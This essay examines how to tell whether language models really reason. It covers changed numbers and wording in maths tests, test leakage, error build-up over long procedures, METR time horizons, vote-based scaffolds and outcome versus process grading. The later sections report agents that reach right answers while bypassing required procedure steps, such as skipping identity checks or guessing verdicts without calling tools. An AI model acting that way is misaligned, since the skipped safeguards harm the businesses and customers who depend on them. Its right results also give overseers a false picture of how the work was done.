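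The small open models of 2024 probably lost a few points on average when the numbers changed, but that doesn't show they failed to reason. Gemma2-9b-it still solved 79% of the questions with new numbers, and it could not have recalled most of those answers.

Phi-2 had the largest drop in the rerun, from 60.0% on the original problems to 39.7% on the new versions. When Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short Python program for each problem and ran the program on a computer, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. It could therefore set up the new problems as well as the originals when it didn't have to do the arithmetic. Using programs raised its score by 27 points on the new versions but only 3 on the originals. The originals may have had easier arithmetic, or Phi-2 may have remembered some of their answers.

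### Rewording

Changing the wording can lower accuracy more than changing the numbers. Długosz and colleagues also rewrote the eight worked examples before each question. They kept the problems and answers the same but reworded the solutions to read "First, calculate ..." and "Next, ...", with each sum on its own line. On the same 100 original questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 21%, while Gemma-2-9b's fell only from 69% to 67%.

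Llama-3-8B often gave no answer at all under the new layout. A blank is a different kind of failure from a wrong sum, and it says little about whether the model could have solved the problem. This was also a base model, without further training to follow instructions, so it depended heavily on the examples to learn what to produce. When the examples asked for Python instead, it scored 48%. (How 15 newer models cope with reworded requests belongs to the later comparison of capability and reliability.)

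### Leaked questions can look like a missing rule

A model's training text may contain public test questions with their answers. Suppose a model can solve a fraction *a* of new problems and has memorised the answers to a fraction *r* of the public test, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. It will score *r* + (1 − *r*)*a* on the public test and *a* on new questions of equal difficulty, a drop of *r*(1 − *a*).

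If a model can solve 80% of new problems and has memorised half the test, it scores 90% on the public questions and 10 points lower on new ones. Memorising about one question in five would be enough to explain Phi-2's drop from 53.0% to 41.4% in the original study. Memorisation can raise a strong model's score much less. GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the new questions, so its score could have dropped by only about five points even if it had memorised the whole test. The lack of a drop in such a model therefore doesn't show that the test questions hadn't leaked.

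A model that relies on matching familiar patterns can show the same drop in accuracy even if none of the test questions leaked into its training data. Changing only the names in a question does not help distinguish these two causes, because a memorised numerical answer is still correct when Olivia becomes Maria.

A second set of fresh questions is more useful. If leakage caused the drop, the model should score about the same on any two fresh sets of equal difficulty, because it has memorised neither. If the model instead relies on familiar patterns, it should do better on fresh questions with common names and round numbers than on equally hard ones with unusual names and numbers.

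Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tested 101 models on newly generated questions from 44 kinds of task, including sorting, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs). A program generates each question and works out every correct answer. They estimate that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible questions. Even if a model's training text contained 10¹² of a task's questions, the chance that a newly generated one was among them would be below one in a thousand.

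Even when the exact question is new, its answer may already have been published. One of the tasks is to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. On an ordinary board with no extra conditions, this has 92 solutions, all published long ago. In the toy problem, new numbers nearly always change the answer. New questions therefore guard better against memorization when the answer changes with the question. Srivastava and colleagues don't try to rule out that a model learned a general method from similar problems, which they count as genuine learning. This fits the idea of structured competence, since people also learn carrying from worked examples.

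Low scores on fresh questions are not evidence of leakage, because the questions may simply be hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56% on the hardest group of tasks in *BeyondBench*, which are hard for anyone. To estimate the effect of leakage, a tester needs to compare scores on fresh questions with scores on public questions of the same difficulty.

New questions also become less reliable as a test once they are published, because later models may have trained on them. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic, notes that the benchmark was public before the model's training data ended in February 2025. Good results might therefore come from better reasoning or from familiarity with the test. Drawing new numbers for the templates would partly address this, though the model may have learned the templates too.

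### Irrelevant facts

Adding irrelevant facts to problems produced the largest drops in accuracy in the 2024 study, and Ivanova and colleagues agreed that these drops were significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question without the extra fact generally didn't help, though a few of the weaker models improved a great deal.

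The models' mistakes may have come from a reasonable reading of the question. People seldom mention a fact in a mathematics problem for no reason, so a reader might suppose that the small kiwis don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this idea with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant facts, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. The models' scores dropped much as scores had in the original study.

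A different model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each added fact was truly irrelevant, and passed only 117 of the 945. One rejected fact was that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 that passed, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few questions, this test could miss a real drop of a few points, but not one as large as GPT-4o's original 32 points.

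The post's results suggest that the improvement came from better questions rather than better models, because the drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, which was the same version as in 2024. The post draws a slightly different conclusion, that the 2024 findings no longer describe the leading models.

The weak point is the judge, because GPT-5.5 is itself a language model and may have rejected the facts that tend to mislead language models, leaving only easy questions. Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, kept 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The two agreed only modestly about which facts were irrelevant, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Human readers who had not seen the models' answers would be better judges.

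Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every mistake models made in the original study. In another of its questions, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, which were 10% lower last year, and the model has to work out what he should pay now. The listed prices come to $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. It is hard to find a sensible reading that gives the lower figure.

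### Unfamiliar conventions and unlikely answers

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave models "counterfactual" tasks, which change an assumption that usually holds. In the arithmetic version, models added two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16 as well as in base 10. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63. The units add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. Someone who knows how to carry only has to change the number at which they do it, from ten to nine.

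A model might also fail because it doesn't know what base nine is. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked each model which number follows a given number in that base. According to the summary in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), performance still fell consistently and substantially on the unusual tasks, even though the models understood the instructions.

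This is probably because text about base ten is far more common. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models calculate better with numbers that appear more often in their training text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect for answers. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was unlikely. The decoding procedure was the same in both cases, so a solver who only followed the rule would have done equally well on both.

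GPT-4 seems to have relied on which words usually appear together in text. But that can't explain the 13%, since nobody guesses an unlikely sequence of words exactly. It probably applied the rule to some extent but sometimes replaced the right word with a more familiar one. Similarly, the drop in base nine could mean that the model can carry but keeps reverting to base ten.

These results are about models from 2023. More recent evidence on unfamiliar symbols is thin. *INDUCTION* (2026) tested models on finding logical formulas that fit a set of examples, and included a small trial in which nonsense words such as "Blorp" and "Wump" replaced the usual letters. On 30 problems, Gemini 3 went from 12 correct to 10, and GPT-5.2 went from 20 to 22. This rules out a collapse, but changes of two problems in either direction are too small to mean anything. (Dai and Fan changed the symbol that models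 had to count, with effects that a later section describes.)

The effect of new numbers on school mathematics performance depends on the size of the model. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. By late 2024, the strongest models showed almost no drop. They score close to the maximum on the test, so we can no longer learn much from it about what their success depends on.

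### Is the changed task still the same task?

A critic can always object that the changed version of a problem was harder. That was true of the toy template and probably of some of the irrelevant facts. Base nine is plainly harder for people who grew up with base ten.

Giving both versions of a problem to people can show whether the change made it harder. If their accuracy falls as much as the model's, the drop reflects the difficulty of the change. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a grade-school student who understood the mathematics would not be confused by new names, which is plausible, but they tested no students. People and models would also have to be tested under matching conditions. An adult with pencil, paper and time would probably get most base-nine sums right, but would make many more mistakes if they had to answer at once.

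Another answer is to check directly that the two versions match. A tester can keep the numbers of digits and carries the same, or have several readers confirm that an added fact makes no difference. Versions that are equally hard for people still may not be equally hard for a model. In the addition test by Ivanova and colleagues, Llama-3-8B read any number of up to three digits as one token, while Phi-3.5-mini read one digit at a time. Going from 85 to 185 therefore gave Phi an extra token and Llama none. This may partly explain why larger numbers hurt Phi's sums much more than Llama's.

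It also helps to change one thing at a time. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* notes that the main GSM-Symbolic questions change names and numbers together, so a drop in accuracy can't be traced to either change alone. If accuracy drops when only the numbers change, that shows only that success depended on the numbers in some way. The cause could be a memorised answer, weak arithmetic or a preference for familiar sums, all of which are compatible with knowing how to solve the problem.

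Success across many kinds of change is stronger evidence that a model follows a general rule than success after any single change. If new names make no difference, the model isn't relying on the old ones, and if it does as well with new numbers of equal difficulty, it isn't recalling the answer. If it also succeeds after rewording and in an unfamiliar base, a general rule is the simplest remaining explanation. However, a routine that works only within a certain range of lengths could still pass all of these tests if none of them made the procedure longer.

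## What happens as the procedure gets longer?

Even a solver that knows the general rule will fail more often on longer procedures, because it has more chances to slip. To distinguish slips from not knowing the rule, a tester needs to know how steeply accuracy would fall from slips alone.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model carries out every step correctly with the same probability p, which is its step accuracy. Suppose also that errors on different steps are independent and that the model never repairs one. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is then pᵗ. To find the longest procedure it completes at a chosen success rate s, set pᵗ equal to s and take logarithms:

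t = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is the model's horizon length at that success rate.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 steps | 2.1 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to the score on a one-step test but lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship to argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete is growing fast.

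Each of the assumptions can fail. If step accuracy drops as the procedure goes on, success falls faster than pᵗ. If the model catches some of its mistakes, success falls more slowly. The average success rate over easy and hard cases also falls more slowly, even when each case follows the formula exactly.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. In their example, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32, so the totals would be 88, 57, −7 and −39.

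Seven open-weight models each ran on 100 instances, with no written reasoning. On the first word, all but the two smallest models were almost always right. But by the fifteenth word, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, 86% of its runs would still have been error-free.

The near-perfect first turn is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up 88 and report it. The second word is the first that also requires addition. Sinha and colleagues tested the parts separately and found that models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. Models gradually became less accurate when adding supplied numbers to a running total, and they did worse when they also had to look the numbers up. So the difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total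 while doing something else.

Step accuracy also fell as the runs went on, even though earlier mistakes should not lower the score on later steps. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model updated its own last total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. For example, a model that reports 47 after "coach" and −17 after "doubt" has failed the run, but its second update is right because 47 − 64 is −17.

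The model might do worse simply because the conversation had become longer, or because it now contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these two likely causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at turn 1 when all the earlier answers are right, the length of the conversation caused the drop. Adding more errors doesn't change the length, so any further drop comes from the errors.

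Both effects appeared. The smaller models did worse at turn 100 even with an error-free history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network), such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect with an error-free history but got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this decline self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a transcript full of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another wrong total.

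Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed half its runs so early, though. A run counts as failed from its first error, and until then the model has seen no errors of its own. The effect matters after the first mistake, in tasks where a solver could still recover.

Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. One agent on a shopping site kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. That behavior fits self-conditioning, but the agent may also have had no better strategy.

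### What reasoning mode changes

When the Qwen3 models wrote out intermediate work before answering (reasoning mode), they were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one of only right answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because further training that rewarded right answers weakened the models' tendency to continue the text as it stands, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. They also noticed that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models may have avoided the errors by adding up all the words again instead of carrying a total forward.

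Asking the Gemma3 models, which lack this training, to think step by step did not remove the effect. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but only because a running total needs nothing older than the last answer. Asking models to check their previous total first had mixed results. The checking used up the space for text, and some models made new mistakes in the process.

A second test gave each model many words in a single turn and measured the largest number of words it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could add up no more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the formula, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini about one in 540.

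These figures are rough because they come from 20 to 50 instances per model. The task is also less of a procedure than the turn-by-turn version, since a solver can add a list of numbers in any order. The figures come from 2025 models, so they are probably a poor guide to how far the models of late 2026 would get.

### Why Panda and colleagues found a slower fall

On the arithmetic benchmark that supplied the five-step example, average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. With a constant error rate per step, it would have fallen much further. A solver that completes five steps 63% of the time would need to get each step right 91.2% of the time. At that rate it would complete ninety-five steps about 0.015% of the time, less than a thousandth of the observed figure. Conversely, a solver that completes ninety-five steps 20% of the time should complete five steps 92% of the time, rather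 than the observed 63%.

One explanation would be that models become more careful as they go on, but averaging can produce the same curve without that. Suppose half of all attempts have a step accuracy of 99% and the other half 79%, and that neither figure ever changes:

| Steps | Success at 99% | Success at 79% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 31% | 63% |
| 15 | 86% | 3% | 44% |
| 45 | 64% | 0% | 32% |
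| 95 | 38% | 0% | 19% |

The average starts and ends almost exactly where the real one does. It falls steeply at first because the weaker half is failing, then more gently once the weaker half can fall no further. Anyone who saw only the last column might think that errors become rarer as the procedure goes on.

Panda and colleagues averaged over models and types of procedure that differ widely. Across all lengths, Mistral-7B-Instruct got 1.5% of the answers right and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 60%. Models also did about 35 points better on procedures that only add or only subtract than on those that only multiply or only divide.

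Some long procedures are hardly more difficult than short ones. Judging by the prompt Panda and colleagues print, every step in the simplest setting combines the latest result with the second input. Ninety-five additions starting from 6 and 3 then come to 6 + 95 × 3, or 291, and a solver who notices this needs only one multiplication and one addition. Several of the stronger models stayed highly accurate on addition and subtraction even in the longest procedures. Repeatedly multiplying by a fraction below 1 soon gives an answer that rounds to zero at the three decimal places the marking program compares.

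Other procedures get harder at every step. Some of the multiplication answers are as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and errors there may reflect trouble with enormous numbers more than a lost place in the procedure. The overall curve therefore doesn't reveal whether any one model's step accuracy rises, falls or stays the same. A better test would follow one model through procedures of one kind, with numbers that stay the same size. (Dai and Fan did something close to this with counting, where the failure turned out to be abrupt, as a later section describes.)

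### Looking back, skipping steps and answering early

Panda and colleagues also varied how far back a step's inputs could come from. In the simplest procedures a step needs only the latest result, while in others it can use values from up to seven steps earlier, so the solver has to keep more values available. Average accuracy was 23.85 points lower at the seven-step setting than at the simplest.

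Part of that difference may come from mixing operations rather than from looking back. Only the simplest setting included procedures that used a single operation throughout, and models did about 22 points better on those than on mixed procedures. Unless the comparison used only mixed procedures, it overstates the effect of looking back.

Many failures on long procedures were outputs with no answer that the marking program could read, rather than wrong sums. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps, which could account for more than half of the 43-point drop in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the worst case, losing 61 points. The share of its outputs that included the full number of steps also fell by 57 points.

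Some models answered before carrying out the steps. In one example, the inputs are 8 and 7 and the right answer is 8. Mistral-7B-Instruct first answered 12, then worked through every step correctly to reach 8, but gave 12 again as the final result. Across the benchmark, models almost never replaced a wrong first answer with a right one.

However, the model may have carried out a step that is missing from its output. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, often printed only the answer. The prompt invites this because it instructs the model to show all intermediate steps but also to output only the answer.

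Besides the single run per instance, another weakness of the benchmark is how it scores division by zero. Panda and colleagues kept procedures that divide by zero to see whether models would report the problem. But the program that generates the expected answers skips any step it can't compute, so the expected answer becomes the last value it did compute. A model that correctly says the result is undefined would be marked wrong. Longer procedures have more chances to divide by zero, so this probably makes the decline look somewhat steeper than it is.

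### The number of rules matters as well as the number of steps

In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested language models on finite-state machines, which are tables of rules such as "from cat, on action red, go to desk". The model starts in one state, receives an action each turn, and reports the new state. They compared two machines with 80 rules each, one with 2 states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and 2 actions.

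Over 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the correct path about half the time with 2 states and every time with 40. A 50% success rate over 50 steps means a step accuracy of about 98.6%, so a small difference per step is enough to explain the gap. Samiei and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones, but they did not test this directly. Accuracy also collapsed when the model had to apply two actions in one turn without writing anything down, and largely recovered in reasoning mode. This agrees with what Sinha and colleagues found for sums.

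### Measuring length in human working time

Most real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It runs each model on software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way.

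*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates how long tasks can be, measured by the time they take human experts, before a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR published the method, these horizons were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, respectively. Across models, the 80% horizon was generally four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and both had been doubling about every seven months.

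Horizons have grown much longer since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that pᵗ applies here too, with minutes of human time in place of steps. Each agent would then have a half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, since it has to get through both hours. The 80% horizon would be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon.

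For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that predicts 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. But the general finding of a horizon four to six times shorter corresponds to a ratio of 17% to 25%, below the predicted 32%. Newer models mostly show the same gap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports fits to METR's later data that imply a ratio of 25% or less for nine of the ten models with the longest horizons. In an older set of runs, GPT-5 came closer to the prediction, at about 29%.

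A ratio below 32% means that agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant failure rate and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls during a task.

### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

The averaging problem applies here too. Ord pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, and that an average over them would fall more slowly than pᵗ even if each task had a constant failure rate. Zhao proves that a curve of the kind METR fits, with a ratio of a quarter or less, could always have come from averaging over such tasks. The curve alone therefore can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

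Running each task more than once can help show whether failure rates stay constant during a task. If a task takes a person t minutes and has a constant failure rate of r per minute, one run succeeds with probability e^(−rt). Two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2rt), the same as one run on a task twice as long. This holds for every r, so it also holds for an average over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. If failure rates are constant, requiring both of two runs to succeed should therefore halve the 50% horizon, and requiring all of four should quarter it. The horizon would shrink by more if failure rates fell during a task, and by less if they rose.

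Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for four successes was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as they did for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the office tasks in Thinkingbox. Zhao's own estimates showed no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model, and they pointed to a rising rate for all five of the longest-horizon models in METR's older set of runs.

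The argument that the rate rises is much weaker than the argument that a fall has not been proven. In METR's newer set, the evidence for a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, not estimated ones. The method also treats a two-hour task as a longer version of a one-hour task, but they are different tasks, and one that takes people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for a model. Settling the question would require stopping the same task at several points and running each part repeatedly.

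### A million steps without an error

If a model's step accuracy can't be raised far enough, a scaffold can try to catch the errors instead. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves disks between three pegs one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. (Whether earlier failures on this puzzle showed a lack of reasoning is a dispute for a later section.)

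The MAKER system sends the model a new request for every move. Each request contains a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model replies with the next move and the new position. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, which made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand. At that rate, the model on its own would probably make a mistake within the first 700 moves.

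MAKER therefore puts each move to a vote. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To see how well this works, suppose there is one right answer, with probability p, and one wrong answer. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is then

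pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With a step accuracy of 99.9% and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. Over the whole puzzle, the formula gives:

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect solution at 99.9% step accuracy | At 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 98.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes at each step, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer procedures would need only a few more votes per step.

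The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Two models can both have an average step accuracy of 99.9% but make errors in different ways. One might have a 0.1% chance of error on every move, while the other is always right on 999 moves out of 1,000 and always wrong on the remaining one. Voting would almost certainly get the first model through the puzzle, but the second would go wrong at about a thousand places no matter how many votes were taken. Voting lowers accuracy on any step where the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the model has a 40% chance of being right on a step, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time.

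Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by counting the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every move had the same small chance of error, there should have been at most one or two such moves in the whole puzzle, but there were many more when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. MAKER discards both kinds of answer and requests new ones. This removed some of the shared errors but not all, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

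Sinha and colleagues had also tried majority voting on their running-total task, but it barely helped. With two words per turn and no written reasoning, the model was usually wrong, so a majority was no better. With one word per turn, all the votes on a turn were based on the same long history, including any mistakes in it. MAKER gives the model a short request with a correct position each time, and in the team's trials the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. This fits the view that the long history hurt performance, since the model could keep applying the rule without it.

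But the whole system achieved this reliability, not the model alone. The scaffold stored the position of the disks, started each step and counted the votes, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as one step. Each move in the puzzle also has a single right answer, which the model usually finds. Neither is guaranteed in office work. If a model misreads a company's refund policy in the same way every time, as Astra may have done on some of the 147 tasks it never solved, all its votes will be for the same wrong refund.

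## Does a right result show that the steps were followed?

An agent can pay the right refund without following the refund policy. Outcome grading, which scores only the final answer or final state, counts that run as a success. Process grading, which scores whether the model carried out the required steps in a permitted order, counts it as a failure.

Suppose a shop tells its agent to confirm the customer's identity, look up the order, check that the purchase is less than 30 days old, take off 10% if the customer has opened the item, and pay the rest. A customer who bought an $80 jacket 20 days ago has opened it and wants to return it. The right refund is $72, and an agent could reach it without following the procedure in at least four ways:

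- It takes a shortcut, using the price and date in the customer's message without opening the order record.
- It makes two errors that cancel. It reads a price of $90 from the wrong line and takes off 20%, which also leaves $72.
- It skips the identity check, but the customer happens to be genuine.
- It doesn't know whether the shop takes back opened items, and guesses that it does.

The formula x²/y is a shortcut through the five-step arithmetic procedure that gives the right answer for every input, whereas trusting the customer's message fails when a customer lies or misremembers.

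### When a skipped check matters

Suppose one refund request in 200 comes from an impostor. An agent that never confirms identity but makes no other mistakes will reach the right result 99.5% of the time. An agent that always confirms identity but gets 2% of the amounts wrong will be right 98% of the time. Grading only the results ranks the first agent higher, although that agent pays every impostor. A test of 100 requests drawn at random has a 61% chance of containing no impostor, in which case the first agent gets a perfect score.

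The tester can catch a skipped identity check without looking at the steps by including impostors in the test. This works for dangers the tester has thought of. It doesn't help when the step is required for its own sake, as when a bank must by law check its customers' identities or an auditor needs a record of the check.

Thinkingbox inspects the final database, which reveals errors such as a duplicate record or a wrongly cancelled booking. This check can miss a skipped look-up, because looking something up usually doesn't change the database.

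A lucky guess can also be hard to detect from the result. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent gets an emailed request to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people called Zhang. An agent that picks one at random has a one in three chance of reaching the right person. Ye and colleagues give a run zero if the agent sends the message without first asking which Zhang is meant. Nine of the 14 models they tested scored zero in all three runs.

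### Business procedures, whole or one step at a time

SOP-Bench, which Nandi and colleagues released in 2025, has more than 2,000 tasks based on standard operating procedures, the written instructions companies give their staff. Human experts wrote the procedures, which cover 12 business fields such as healthcare, logistics and finance. Each task comes with a human-validated answer and tools that return prepared results. The benchmark uses the validated answer to calculate its success rate. In one of its scaffolds, Claude 4 Opus succeeded on 72.4% of tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63.3%.

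Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, used SOP-Bench to measure how many right answers came from runs that followed the procedure. They ran four open-weight models on 13 of its task sets, for a total of 15,475 runs, and recorded every tool call. In half the runs, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other half, a server gave it one step at a time and released the next only after the model reported on the last. In this second setup, as in the MAKER system for the Tower of Hanoi, the scaffold keeps track of the current step instead of the model.

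They counted a run as following the procedure if it called at least half of the tools expected for that task:

| Model | Followed the procedure, whole → stepwise | Right without following it, whole procedure | Change in all right answers, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 4.5% of runs | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 3.1% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 2.1% | −4.7 |
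| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 2.3% | −3.8 |

With stepwise delivery, the share of runs that reached the right answer without following the procedure fell to 0.3% or less for every model. Three of the four models gave fewer right answers, by more than the margin of error. Ministral gave more, but its gain is within the margin of error.

The overall share of such answers was small even with the whole procedure, but it was very large on one set of 90 tasks about verifying a company before doing business with it. There, between 31% and 49% of each model's right answers came from runs that had called fewer than half the expected tools. (The introduction to the paper describes these runs as having used none of the tools, which is stronger than what the measure shows.)

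Giving the models one step at a time nearly ended this, but they also gave fewer right answers. Kimi went from 71 right out of 90 to 54, and DeepSeek from 73 to 35. Only 37 of DeepSeek's 73 right answers had come from runs that followed the procedure. Making it carry out the steps removed the other 36 and didn't replace them with new right answers. Perhaps the models could infer the expected answer from the request more easily than they could work it out with the tools, or they mishandled what the tools returned. The counts don't show which explanation is correct. In either case, the 73 right answers were poor evidence that DeepSeek could carry out the verification.

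Clearer instructions can make shortcuts easier. In a separate comparison, Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures to spell out which tool to use at each step, which thresholds applied and what to do in unusual cases. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of its right answers that it reached by bypassing the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. With the thresholds written out, the model could sometimes work out the verdict without calling the tools.

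### What stepwise delivery gains and loses

The main gain from stepwise delivery is predictability. When given the whole procedure at once, Ministral used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls on each set of tasks, and as many as 44 on one, so a supervisor could hardly have predicted the next run. Stepwise delivery reduced the number of sequences for the three larger models. On a procedure for classifying dangerous goods, GLM went from six sequences to one. Ministral followed the procedures much more often with stepwise delivery, but it also used more sequences.

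Giving a model one step at a time reduces its autonomy, because it can't look ahead or detect that a later step conflicts with an earlier one. With stepwise delivery, the share of runs that were both right and faithful to the procedure, averaged over the four models, fell by 21.6 points on classifying videos, where the procedure branches many times. The share rose by 39.8 points on detecting faked web traffic, where the models had often stopped following the procedure when given all of it at once. Stepwise delivery also cost two to three times as much, because the server resends the growing conversation at each step.

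The comparison favours stepwise delivery because Schabert and Peters corrected faults in the procedures using records from stepwise runs on the same tasks, and gave the stepwise models some extra instructions, such as how to treat an empty result. The measure is also lenient, since it ignores the order of the calls, the values the model passed to each tool and whether the model used the results. An agent could skip the identity check, make most of the other calls and still pass. When Schabert and Peters required a call to every expected tool, stepwise delivery lowered GLM's faithfulness from 87% to 84% and Kimi's from 89% to 83%.

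### Asking for the intermediate results

A tester can also ask for the result of each step. *PROCBENCH* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024) gave models 5,520 problems of 2 to 25 steps and required every intermediate state as well as the final one. In one kind of problem, the model deletes the listed letters from a string one at a time and writes what is left after each deletion.

The main score is the number of correct states before the first mistake, divided by the number of states in the model's list or the correct list, whichever is longer. If a problem has eight steps and the model gets five right before a mistake in the sixth, it scores 5/8, even if the later states are correct. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the seven models, got the whole sequence right on 65.6% of problems with 2 to 6 steps and 33.3% of those with 17 to 25.

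As problems got longer, the share of correct final states fell in nearly the same way as the scores for the steps. This contrasts with the company-verification tasks. Many of the answers here are strings or lists that a model is unlikely to produce by accident, and an early mistake usually carries through to the end. A verdict such as "approve" or "reject" is much easier to reach without following the steps correctly.

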